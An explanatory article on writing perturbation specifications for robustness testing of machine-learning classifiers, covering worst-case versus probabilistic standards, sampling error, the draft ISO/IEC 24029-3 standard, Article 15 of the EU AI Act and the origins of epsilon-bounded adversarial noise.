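# Specifying perturbations for robustness testing of machine learning systems

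## What a perturbation specification contains

Robustness testing checks whether a machine learning system still works when its inputs, or the conditions that produce them, change. For example, a classifier that reads traffic signs learns from thousands of labelled photographs, and its developers usually measure its accuracy on other photographs from the same collection, which they kept out of training. On the road, the light is poorer, the lens gets dirty and the camera occasionally drops a frame, so accuracy on the original collection is a weak guide to accuracy in use.

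Each such change is a *perturbation*. A *perturbation specification* must be written before testing. It states which perturbations the system must withstand, how large they may be, what the system should do when they occur, and what result counts as a pass. Without one, two testers can correctly reach opposite verdicts on the same classifier.

### Robustness of what, and to what

A model is commonly defined as robust when small changes in input cause only small changes in output. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) shows that this definition leaves open which changes count, how small they must be, which output must stay stable, and how stable it must be. The paper distinguishes robustness *of what*, the aspect of performance that must stay stable, from robustness *to what*, the set of changes the system must withstand. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*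 (2021) similarly warns that the results of a robustness analysis depend strictly on how the analyst defines "small" and "perturbation".

The "of what" half of a specification, the performance measure that should hold up, is easy to skip because accuracy seems the obvious choice. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects videos safe for children. Its users care most about precision, the share of admitted videos that are safe, and accept losing some harmless ones. A shop that wants to detect shoplifters may care more about recall, the share of shoplifters it catches, and accept false alarms. Suppose a change in video compression makes the children's filter admit ten harmful and ten harmless videos that it used to block. The filter is now much worse at its job, but its accuracy is unchanged because the ten new errors are offset by ten corrected ones.

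To illustrate the "to what" half of a specification, Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One study tested a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides by altering the images in six ways designed to mislead it, each at three strengths. The other trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both studies used the same measure of how well the network separates true from false positives, before and after the change. A good result on one kind of change would not show that a network is robust to the other.

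Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, adopts a definition by Freiesleben and Grote that fits both. Robustness, on their account, is the relative stability of a *target* under specific interventions on a *modifier*. In the tuberculosis study the target is the network's diagnostic performance and the modifier is the population of patients. The account has two more terms: a domain, meaning the range of changes to the modifier that count, and a tolerance, meaning how far the target may move. (Their "domain" is a range of changes. In most engineering documents the word refers to the inputs a system is built for, and that is how the next paragraphs use it.)

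### The parts of a specification

A perturbation specification starts with the *domain of use*, the range of inputs the system is meant to handle. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), defines a domain as the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment. One of its examples is a face-capture system. Faces must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% of the face must typically be visible, and performance falls off when the camera looks from more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below. For text, maximum sentence length can serve as an attribute. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), written at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for evaluators in the US Department of Defense, lists attributes of the object (size,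 colour, material), of the sensor (location, bandwidth, sensitivity) and of the surroundings (clutter, time of day, weather). It also recommends that evaluators tell the eventual operators which conditions a test covered.

A perturbation can push an input out of the domain. If the sign classifier's domain includes only signs at least 30 pixels wide, shrinking a 32-pixel-wide sign by a fifth puts it outside the domain, at about 26 pixels. The specification has to state whether errors on such inputs count as failures.

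The specification next states the quantity to vary and its *bounds*. A tester can run "multiply every pixel value by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5" but not "brighter or darker". Results can depend almost entirely on the bound. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinarily trained network on images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random noise added. The network stayed correct on 97.64% of noisy copies at a noise radius of 0.03, 76.19% at 0.08 and 47.07% at 0.12.

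Some changes within the bounds are more likely than others, and the specification can *weight* them accordingly. The weighting can affect the score considerably. At the same nominal radius of 0.08, Zhang and colleagues' network scored 76.19% when they drew the noise evenly across the range and 61.88% when they drew it from a bell curve. When nobody knows the right weights, as is often the case, Brown and colleagues suggest measuring performance separately on subsets of the test data. This at least shows where a system is weak without requiring a guess at how often each condition will arise.

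The *expected response* is the part that writers most easily leave implicit. A system under perturbation may have to keep its output, change it within limits, change it in a stated direction, or refuse and hand over to a person or a backup. "Keep its output" has two readings. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, counts a perturbed input as a success when the output matches the output on the original input. By that rule, a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign in every light is perfectly robust to changes in lighting. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the output with the correct label, and exclude inputs that the network got wrong before perturbation, because being "robustly wrong" has no value. Zhao's rule has the practical advantage of needing no correct label, so a tester can use it on unlabelled footage. Software engineers call a test of this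 kind, which compares outputs before and after a known change, a *metamorphic test*.

The last item is the *pass mark*, which is how much failure is acceptable, measured against performance on unperturbed inputs. Tamponi and colleagues base it on the stakes, allowing less failure in clinical decisions than elsewhere.

### Four forms of perturbation

Sorting perturbations into four forms helps because each form needs a different kind of bound. All four can arise for a traffic-sign classifier that works on video from a car. The bounds and responses below are illustrative.

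| Form | Example | What the bound limits | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event condition | The camera delivers no frame | Number of lost frames in a row | Hold the last label for one frame, then report no reading |
| Dimension | Brightness from 50% to 150% of the original | The two ends of the range | Keep the label |
| Noise | Random changes to pixel values, on the whole image or one patch | Change per pixel, size of patch | Keep the label |
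| Semantic change | Snow on the sign | Share of the sign that snow covers | Keep the label while the symbol is legible, otherwise refuse |

An event either happens or does not, so a tester can stage it, though its timing may matter. A dimension such as brightness has a range of values, and someone who tests it at 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150% will miss a failure that occurs only at 60%. Noise is harder still to test because every pixel can change independently. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and even if each could only go up or down by one fixed amount, there would be 2 to the power of 3,072 variants.

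Snow changes what the image shows, and no simple formula turns a clean sign into a snowy one, so the tester needs photographs, an image editor or a simulator. The bound is also harder to write, because the same 30% cover is harmless over the rim of a speed-limit sign but not over the digits. How a change is classified depends partly on how the tester chooses to describe it. Fog, for example, is a semantic change to someone editing photographs but a dimension to someone using a simulator that takes visibility in metres.

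### When the output ought to change

Every example in the table that keeps the label depends on the perturbation being *label-preserving*, meaning that the correct answer is the same before and after the change. This assumption can be wrong without anyone noticing, even when few pixels change. For example, a little ink can close the two open sides of a handwritten 3 and turn it into an 8. A digit classifier that still outputs 3 is then wrong, even though it looks stable.

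In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) built changes of this sort against some of the best defended image classifiers of the time, including ones with a mathematical guarantee that small changes could not alter their output. The guarantee held, but human labellers put the changed images in a different class, so the unchanged output was wrong. Tramèr and colleagues also found that defences against the more familiar attack, where a tiny change flips the output without changing the image's true class, lowered accuracy on these images. If a specification's bound around an image of a 3 is loose enough to include an 8, a proof that the output stays at 3 throughout the bound also proves that the classifier mislabels the 8.

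ISO/IEC calls the two demands *stability*, the extent to which the output stays the same when inputs change, and *sensitivity*, the extent to which it varies. In the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), notes explained that stability means not responding to noise and sensitivity means responding to informative changes. The published edition reverses the note on sensitivity, describing a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output when the input change is informative. This contradicts the definition directly above the note and is probably a drafting error.

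The sign classifier should both keep its label for a 30 limit sign in dull light and change it when the 3 is replaced with an 8. A program that outputs "30" for every image would get a perfect score on a test set made only of label-preserving changes to 30 limit signs. For stability, ISO/IEC requires a criterion to state at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property that should hold.

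### Worst case, average and probability

Write x for an input, y for its correct answer and f(x) for the system's output. The *perturbation set* P(x) is the collection of all changed versions of x that the specification allows. For brightness,

P(x) = { b·x : 0.5 ≤ b ≤ 1.5 }

where b multiplies every pixel value, up to the maximum the image format can hold. Let A(x) be the probability that the system is right on a version x′ drawn from P(x) with the specification's weights:

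A(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = y ]

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set out three standards, which they formulate as goals for training. As test conditions they read:

- Worst-case: f(x′) = y for every x′ in P(x).
- Average-case: the mean of A(x) over the test inputs is at least a stated level.
- Probabilistic: A(x) ≥ 1 − ρ, where ρ is the highest failure rate the specification tolerates for one input.

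When the expected response is not the original label, "f(x′) = y" becomes "f(x′) is an acceptable response", and the rest stays the same.

Suppose one photograph of a stop sign has 100 equally likely allowed variants, and the classifier gets one of them wrong. It fails the worst-case test, but its average accuracy A(x) is 99%. It passes the probabilistic test with ρ at 5% and fails with ρ at 0.5%. Now suppose the variant it gets wrong is low winter sun, and the specification gives this variant a weight of 10% because the car will drive in Norway. A(x) drops to 90% for the same classifier, which now fails the probabilistic test with ρ at 5% too.

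Two classifiers can score the same over a test set under the average standard but differently under the probabilistic standard, even though on a single input the two standards seem to apply different pass marks to the same number. Suppose one classifier fails on a tenth of the variants of each of 100 photographs, while another fails on all variants of ten photographs and on none of the variants of the other ninety. Both average 90%, but under a 5% failure limit the first passes on no photographs and the second passes on ninety.

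Real networks show gaps of this size between the standards. Robey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and it classified 94.38% of unaltered images correctly. They then tested it with noise that could change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Accuracy was 1.25% against noise that an attack algorithm had chosen to do the most damage, and it averaged 91.31% over random noise. For 84.20% of images, the network met a 5% failure limit. Zhang and colleagues' ordinarily trained network shows the same pattern, with 0% under the strongest attacks, 97.64% on average and 93.48% at the 5% limit.

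The last two figures look better than Robey and colleagues' mainly because Zhang and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly before the noise, which was 94.85% of them. If the rest count as failures, 97.64% becomes about 92.6% and 93.48% becomes about 88.7%. The choice of denominator can even reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that *adversarial training*, in which developers train a network on worst-case noise, improves probabilistic robustness as a by-product. In one standard version, 98.73% of the images they count meet the 5% limit, a higher share than for the ordinary network. But the adversarially trained network classified only 83.83% of clean images correctly, so its share of the full test set is about 82.8%, below the ordinary network's. (At larger noise radii, the adversarially trained network does better on either count.) A pass mark should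 therefore be stated with its denominator.

The right standard depends on what produces the perturbations. An attacker looks for the one variant that fails, so the worst case is the relevant one. Perturbations from sources such as weather are not chosen to cause failure. Zhao argues that for systems in benign surroundings, keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold is enough, and that demanding zero risk is often unnecessary. Demanding zero can also increase error. Robey and colleagues prove this for a simple problem with two classes of data, each with a bell-shaped distribution. Under any failure limit above zero, the best achievable error approaches the best ordinary error as the number of input dimensions grows, but at exactly zero a gap remains. In their experiments, a network trained for the probabilistic standard scored 90.63% at the 5% limit but only 0.71% under attack, so a high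 score on that standard does not imply protection against an adversary.

### One input or all of them

The conditions above apply to one input at a time, or to an average over a test set. A *local* property concerns the surroundings of a single input. ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives the example of an image that a network correctly classifies as a car. The property requires that every image made by rotating the original by up to 5 degrees also be classified as a car. Such properties are easy to write, but each guarantee covers only one original image, so every other car image in the dataset needs its own.

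A *global* property, in ISO/IEC's sense, holds over all possible inputs. Specifying one is practical when each input has its own meaning, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because an engineer can write down the valid values for each. It is much harder for images, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own and no one can list all the valid pictures of a car.

Other authors use "global" differently, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) treats global robustness as a condition on any pair of inputs. If that condition strictly requires identical labels for any two nearby inputs, no image classifier with more than one label could satisfy it, because some pair of almost identical images must fall on opposite sides of a boundary. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of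 Deep Learning* (2022) defines global robustness as a sum of local results, with each region of inputs weighted by its probability. Zhao uses a similar definition, the expected value of local robustness over the distribution of inputs. In the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, global robustness includes combinations of input deviations, such as dim light together with a tilted camera. A contract that asks only for "global robustness" could mean any of these.

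### Proof, search and sampling

Testers can check a specification in three broad ways, each suited to a different standard. One is formal proof, which treats the network as a mathematical function and the specification as a statement about it. An algorithm tries to prove or disprove the statement for the entire perturbation set. ISO/IEC lists three possible outcomes: a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion. Only a proof can establish worst-case robustness over a set too large to enumerate, but proofs become hard to obtain as networks grow.

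The attack algorithms in the experiments above search for a failure by following the network's gradients, which indicate how to alter each pixel to increase the error. One failure refutes a worst-case claim, but a search that finds none proves little, because a better algorithm may still find one.

Sampling draws variants at random and counts the failures. It estimates A(x), so it suits the average and probabilistic standards but is poor at finding rare failures. With the stop sign above, a tester who draws 20 of the 100 variants will miss the bad one four times out of five. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence therefore takes 59 draws per input without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand or more takes 2,995. For even rarer failures, Zhao describes adaptive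 multi-level splitting, which concentrates its draws on variants that are already close to failing and moves step by step towards failure.

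## What the draft ISO standard and EU law ask testers to specify

A draft international standard and the European Union's AI Act could make parts of a perturbation specification compulsory. The draft standard covers testing neural networks on data, and developers could adopt it by choice or because a customer's contract requires it. The AI Act is binding law, but it leaves most of the technical detail to European standards that committees are still writing.

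The draft standard, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, is the third part of a series whose second part covers formal proof. The text is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO, 2025). The vote among ISO's national members closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO still lists the document at that stage, so the wording may change before publication. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and the draft uses each for different parts of a specification.

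### Specifying perturbations at inception

The draft divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from inception to retirement. Robustness work starts at inception, before anyone has built the network, when the organisation must document its robustness objectives and the metrics that will measure them. Its first step is to specify the perturbations that the system should withstand, given its domain of use. ISO recommends formally describing each type of perturbation, how it varies and how intense it gets, with a justification. For the traffic-sign classifier, a usable entry might be "fog with visibility from 50 to 1,000 metres, by day and by night, because the cars will use a coastal motorway", as "fog" alone would not be specific enough.

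At this stage, the organisation must also set thresholds, the draft's term for pass marks, and justify them in writing. It may postpone setting them until the design stage, when it can take the network's baseline performance into account, but the draft requires every threshold to be in place before the formal assessment. This rules out changing a threshold after a bad result, though a developer who has run informal trials before the assessment can choose a threshold that the network is already known to meet.

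Testers can derive the list of perturbations top-down or bottom-up. *Top-down* derivation starts from the domain of use and divides it into parts. For a self-driving car, the drafters suggest weather, lighting and road conditions, each of which can be divided further, such as weather into rain, fog and snow. *Bottom-up* derivation starts from failures in the field and uses them to build a fuller description of the domain. For example, an engineer who reviews the sign classifier's errors might find that electronic speed signs flicker, so a short exposure captures only half of the digits, a problem few people would identify by subdividing weather, lighting and road conditions.

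ISO recommends the top-down approach at inception, when there are no field data, and says the later adjustment of risks and domain during development is typically bottom-up. Top-down lists omit anything their writers did not think of. The bottom-up approach relies on field data, which do not include events that have not happened yet or failures that nobody noticed. Most failures of a driver-assistance camera may go unnoticed.

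The specification then applies to the remaining stages. During validation, testers must measure each perturbation separately where possible, as well as "meaningful combinations" of them. The choice of combinations matters because their number grows quickly. Five perturbations can combine in 26 ways, even if each is simply present or absent. Before deployment, engineers often convert a network to less precise arithmetic so that it runs on a cheaper chip, and the draft recommends checking that the converted network still meets its thresholds. In operation, the organisation must regularly collect fresh data and apply the same thresholds to it, more often where the risks are higher. If the network keeps learning, testers must assess it on both the old and the new data, since it may get worse at conditions it used to handle.

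### In-domain and out-of-distribution robustness

The organisation must also document whether it is testing behaviour inside or outside the domain of use. ISO's example is a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. *In-domain robustness* concerns unusual conditions that can occur within that domain, such as people talking in the background, a cheap microphone or technical terms borrowed from English. *Out-of-distribution robustness* concerns inputs or conditions that typically lie outside it, such as Austrian German. A buyer in Austria can use a test on Austrian speakers to judge what to expect from the product, even though the developer did not design it for Austria.

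A change in the mix of inputs also counts as out-of-distribution. For example, if the domain contains equal numbers of male and female speakers, and a speech recogniser gets 96% of words right for men and 90% for women, its overall score is 93%. Its score would be 94.8% at a call centre where 80% of callers are male, and 91.2% at one where 80% are female. This change doesn't alter any individual recording, so it can't be specified as a perturbation set around a single input. Testers can detect its effect only by comparing whole sets of recordings.

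The draft does not fully separate the in-domain and out-of-domain categories. It defines "distribution-shift robustness" under the in-domain heading, although the definition concerns data distributed differently from the training data. Its pass rule for performance drops compares in-domain with out-of-domain data, yet the examples just before it include power-line noise in heart recordings and lighting changes in images, which would be in-domain for most products. A specification is therefore safer if it names the attribute and its range instead of relying on either label. For example, a reader can tell from "Speakers from Germany, any age over 16, background noise up to 60 decibels" which failures are defects and which are disclosed limits.

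The last item to document is the expected response, if the test method needs one. Besides stability and sensitivity, the draft lists *reachability*, which applies to a network that controls something over time. A reachability test checks whether a sequence of the network's own decisions can lead to a particular state, such as a car leaving its lane. Testers therefore need connected sequences of inputs. Because sampling can miss the few sequences that end badly, the draft recommends statistical tests of reachability only when the space of outputs is small. It also allows for robustness by organisational means. If the intended response to a strange input is to call an operator, the test may measure how reliably the system detects strange inputs.

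### How the perturbation selects the data

The four forms of perturbation described earlier (events, dimensions, noise and semantic changes) follow a list in the draft, which states that the list cannot be exhaustive. The form of a perturbation largely determines what data a tester needs, because it determines whether the tester can make the changed input from the original.

ISO distinguishes three types of dataset. A *common dataset* is an ordinary collection of inputs that represents the domain of use, and the test software applies the perturbation to it. *Instance-level contrastive data* are pairs, each with a normal and an abnormal version of the same input. The two versions should form a *minimal pair*, differing only in the perturbation being tested. *Set-level contrastive data* are two separate collections, one normal and one abnormal, which may differ in size and origin. The table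 applies this scheme to examples from this section and the last.

| Perturbation | Source of the changed inputs | Dataset | Natural method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event: camera loses a frame | Delete the frame from recorded video | Common | Direct pass/fail test |
| Dimension: brightness from 50% to 150% | Multiply the pixel values | Common | Direct pass/fail test |
| Noise on every pixel | Draw random values | Common | Estimated failure probability |
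| Semantic change: snow on a sign | Photograph the same sign twice, or edit the photograph | Instance-level pairs | Direct pass/fail test |
| Another domain: Austrian German | Record other speakers | Set-level contrast | Performance drop |

Testers can acquire the data by selecting existing inputs, generating new ones, searching an archive for minimal pairs, or transforming existing inputs. They must document the selection criteria and any software involved. Archives rarely contain true minimal pairs. For example, photographs of the same sign in January and July differ in snow cover, but also in the height of the sun and the leaves behind the sign. Adding snow to a photograph by editing it avoids this problem, but the network may not respond to painted snow as it would to real snow.

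With separate collections, unwanted differences are harder to avoid. The draft requires only that the main difference between the sets be the one under test. In the tuberculosis study described earlier, the American test images came from a different population than the Chinese training images, but they also included lung abnormalities other than tuberculosis, as Tamponi and colleagues note. A lower score on the American images could come from the change of population or from the harder mix of diseases, and a tester cannot separate these causes using the two scores alone.

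### Three ways to reach a verdict

A *performance-drop* test measures the same metric under normal and abnormal conditions and takes the difference. Under the draft's rule, the system counts as robust if the drop is smaller than the threshold. The tester needs correct labels in both conditions, but does not need to know what a given input would be under the other condition. The method therefore suits tests on Austrian German, since no formula turns a Berlin recording into a Viennese one.

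A *direct test*, which the draft calls targeted assessment, applies a known change to each input and checks the system's response. The result is the percentage of inputs that fail. CheckList, for example, tests language systems this way, using automatic edits such as typing errors. ISO reserves direct tests for phenomena that testers understand well enough to model explicitly. If the output should stay the same, the test needs no labels.

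The remaining pass/fail method applies the probabilistic standard from the previous section. The system passes if its estimated failure probability is below a critical probability, which corresponds to ρ. Testers can estimate the failure probability using sampling schemes designed for rare failures.

The draft contains no numerical thresholds, and testers must derive them from the task, the domain, the use case and existing good practice. Two further methods have no pass mark, and ISO recommends them only for comparing networks. One estimates the smallest perturbation that could change a network's decision, and the other measures how sharply its outputs curve as inputs vary. The draft also suggests, less carefully, that low *entropy* across all predictions indicates greater robustness. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its confidence over the possible answers, and the useless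 program that outputs "30" for every image could have very low entropy too.

### A formal description or a collection of examples

Clause 5 of the draft, on the life cycle, recommends formally describing each perturbation. Read literally, this conflicts with the opening of clause 8, on data, which states that in statistical assessment the dimension under test is "not formally defined, but captured implicitly" through data that exhibit it.

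The clauses are consistent if testers use the description to decide what data to collect and then test the system on those data. Suppose the specification covers fog with visibility from 50 to 1,000 metres, and the test team takes 500 photographs on three foggy mornings, all with visibility between 200 and 400 metres. If the classifier passes, the team has learned something about moderate fog in one place and nothing about visibility of 50 metres, but the test report will list the condition only as "fog". The draft requires testers to choose data in accordance with the targeted dimension and to justify the choice, but it gives no procedure for checking that the data cover the described range. A simple procedure would be to record the visibility for each photograph and report results by visibility band, including any bands with no photographs.

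The tension mostly disappears when software applies the perturbation, because the rule it follows, such as the brightness rule in the table, is a formal description. The opening of Clause 8 is too broad even for the draft's own methods, since a direct test requires an explicit model of the change. The opening best fits set-level comparisons, which are also the tests whose written descriptions most need checking against the data.

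### Sampling error and the pass rule

The choice between pairs and separate sets also affects how much a result can prove. Suppose the sign classifier gets 95% of clear images right and 92% of foggy ones, with 1,000 images in each condition, and the specification allows a drop of up to 5 points. The measured drop is 3 points, so the classifier is robust to fog under the draft's rule.

Another 1,000 images would give a slightly different figure, however. If the clear and foggy images are separate random samples, with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and n images each, the standard error of the drop is

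√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ] = √(0.0000475 + 0.0000736) ≈ 0.0110

or 1.1 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.8 to 5.2 points. The upper end is over the limit, so the data are compatible with a classifier that should fail.

Now suppose the 1,000 foggy images are the same scenes as the clear ones. The tester can then count how each answer changed. Say that b = 40 images went from right to wrong and c = 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy again falls from 950 correct answers to 920, but the standard error is now

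√[ (b + c) − (b − c)²/n ] / n = √(50 − 0.9) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0070

| Data | Measured drop | Standard error | 95% interval | Whole interval under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets of 1,000 | 3 points | 1.1 points | 0.8 to 5.2 | No |
| 1,000 minimal pairs | 3 points | 0.7 points | 1.6 to 4.4 | Yes |

Pairs help because many of the same difficult signs cause errors in both conditions. One of two separate sets may contain more difficult signs by chance, which would look like an effect of fog, but pairing cancels out this difference. The gain depends on how much the errors overlap. If the classifier's errors in fog were independent of its errors in clear weather, about 76 images would go from right to wrong and 46 from wrong to right, and the paired formula would give the same 1.1 points as separate sets. At the accuracies in this example, about 475 pairs would be enough to bring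 the whole interval under the limit, compared with nearly 1,200 images per condition for separate sets.

The draft's pass rule compares the measured drop with the threshold and does not mention sampling error, so a classifier that should fail is more likely to pass a small test. With 1,000 separate images per condition, a classifier whose true accuracy falls 6 points, from 95% to 89%, would have a measured drop under 5 points, and so pass, about one time in five. With 100 images per condition, it would pass about one time in three. Clause 8 mentions confidence intervals, but for the variation between networks retrained on different samples of the training data.

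A specification can close this gap by requiring the upper end of a confidence interval to be below the threshold, but it must also define the interval. With a one-sided 95% bound, a common choice when only large drops matter, the upper limit for the separate sets is about 4.8 points, and the classifier passes after all. The threshold, confidence level and type of interval all belong in the specification before testing starts.

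Testers need to fix the method in advance for the same reason. On the paired data, a performance-drop test measures a drop of 3 points. A direct test that expects unchanged outputs counts the 50 images whose answer changed between right and wrong, plus any on which one wrong answer replaced another, so the failure rate is at least 5%. If both thresholds are "lower than 5", the classifier passes the performance-drop test and fails the direct test on the same data.

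### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act imposes robustness requirements on *high-risk* systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, has five paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life.
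- Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.
- Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it.
- Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, in particular those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible means. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
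- Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attacks, including manipulated training data and *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make the model err.

(Tamponi and colleagues place resilience in paragraph 3 and feedback loops in paragraph 4. In the official text both are in paragraph 4.)

Of the parts of a perturbation specification, the article mainly covers the kinds of perturbation. It sets no bounds or pass marks and mentions possible responses only in general terms. Its wording, "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible", could support a limit of 1 point or 10. The draft ISO standard treats resistance to adversarial examples as a form of in-domain robustness, while the Act puts it under cybersecurity. A company that follows the Act's division may therefore assign noise to one team and attacks to another, even though both kinds of test alter the same inputs.

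One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, comes closer to requiring a written domain of use. The recital, which the Spanish AI supervisor quotes in a guide for developers (AESIA, 2025), refers to mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it runs outside "certain predetermined boundaries". A system can do this only if someone has written down the boundaries in a form it can check.

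### Standards that do not exist yet

The Act relies on *harmonised standards* to supply the missing detail. The European Commission requests these European standards and then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. They are voluntary, but if a developer follows them, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding legal requirements. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. The Commission requested detailed technical specifications of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

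The committees drafting the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The two European standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC (2025), then agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, and it covers quality management in companies that supply AI systems.

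Partly because of these delays, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026) amended the Act to postpone its high-risk rules. High-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as education, employment and law enforcement, must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

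The European robustness standard can easily be mistaken for another document because the part numbers have changed. In December 2025, AESIA still named prEN 18229-2, then titled "Accuracy and robustness", as the future basis for assessing both. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the same number as "Transparency" and showed no part on robustness. The German standards institute's *AI trustworthiness framework* has since recorded separate projects for Part 4, Accuracy, and Part 5, Robustness. Both started on 4 August 2026, so they are very unlikely to produce finished standards by the end of that year. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below that title describes transparency.

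In the meantime, developers have non-binding guidance. AESIA's guide includes an example of a system that flags reports to the police as possibly false. Testers select equal numbers of true and false reports and create new versions of each by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a general Spanish vocabulary. The example specifies the source of the data and the type and size of the change, which is more than Article 15 does. But changing 5% of the words can also change a report's meaning. In a 200-word report, that is ten words, and if one change removes a "not" or turns a stolen phone into a stolen car, the original label may no longer be correct. AESIA considers it especially serious when the system classifies a true report as false, so the test should also count these errors separately.

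### General standards or one for each sector

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends a small number of *horizontal* standards, which apply across sectors, with additions for particular sectors or types of system where necessary. The JRC argues that all developers can follow the same rules for choosing tests and justifying the choice, although no standard can prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system. It considers too many requirements counterproductive, especially if they are abstract. It also expects horizontal requirements to be clear enough for developers to see how they apply to their own product.

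Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They argue that robustness depends so much on context that developers will be free to interpret a text written for every system as they like, and that compliance may then become superficial. They add that the Commission's request allows for specifications by domain, and that the Commission expects at least a range of technical options with guidance on applying them. In their view, the ISO series does not meet this need because it covers only neural networks and treats them as a single category.

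They propose standards in layers. Horizontal standards would set common principles and terms, and below them each domain would have its own standard with a catalogue of perturbations. The catalogue would be organised by use case, data type and model type, and would list the causes of each perturbation and possible remedies. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, benchmarks and *regulatory sandboxes*, which are supervised environments for trying out systems under realistic conditions. Developers could propose new methods for the repository without waiting for the next edition of a standard.

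The ISO draft, which Tamponi and colleagues had not seen when they wrote, provides a partial test of the dispute. It is about as horizontal as a robustness standard for neural networks can be, and it imposes a procedure in which testers document and justify the domain, perturbations, data and threshold. Yet two manufacturers of the same sign classifier could allow drops of 2 and 10 points in fog, justify each plausibly, and both conform. This supports the case for sector standards, because only people who know about driving can say which drop is dangerous. The draft also lacks rules on sampling error and on checking the data against the written range. Those rules would be the same for road signs and X-rays, so a better horizontal standard could include them.

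A sector may also not be the right unit. The kidney-cancer and tuberculosis networks that Tamponi and colleagues compare both work on medical images, yet they need entirely different tests. A standard for medical imaging would therefore have to be subdivided before it could set any bounds. The proposed catalogues do cover individual use cases, but someone would have to write and update a very large number of them, and the committees have so far struggled to finish a handful of general texts.

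The repository would be quicker to update than a standard if someone maintained it, but Tamponi and colleagues describe an existing OECD catalogue of tools and metrics as out of date. Its legal effect is a larger problem. They intend developers' contributions to be informative only, and the JRC notes that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. A developer who used a test from the repository would still have to show the authorities that it was adequate, unless a harmonised standard required that test.

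## Distance-bounded noise on images and other inputs

Research on adversarial examples mostly uses a far shorter specification than the ISO draft calls for. The tester picks a distance measure and a number, epsilon (ε), and the perturbation set is every input within ε of the original. The system must answer correctly on all of them. No one has to list weather conditions or photograph signs in fog, and an algorithm can search the set or prove a statement about it. But the set leaves out most of the changes that affect cameras and sensors in use.

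### How the bound arose

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, began without a bound. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The exact answer is hard to compute, so the paper approximated it with a standard optimisation algorithm. Changes that people could hardly see made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of photographs "ostrich". Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while tailored changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero.

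The smallest change that alters a classifier's output differs from image to image, so a pass/fail test needs a permitted size fixed in advance. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based a limit on how digital images store colour. A typical file records each colour value as one of 256 levels and discards any finer difference. A classifier's output therefore should not change when each colour value changes by less than 1/255 of the range, however many pixels are affected.

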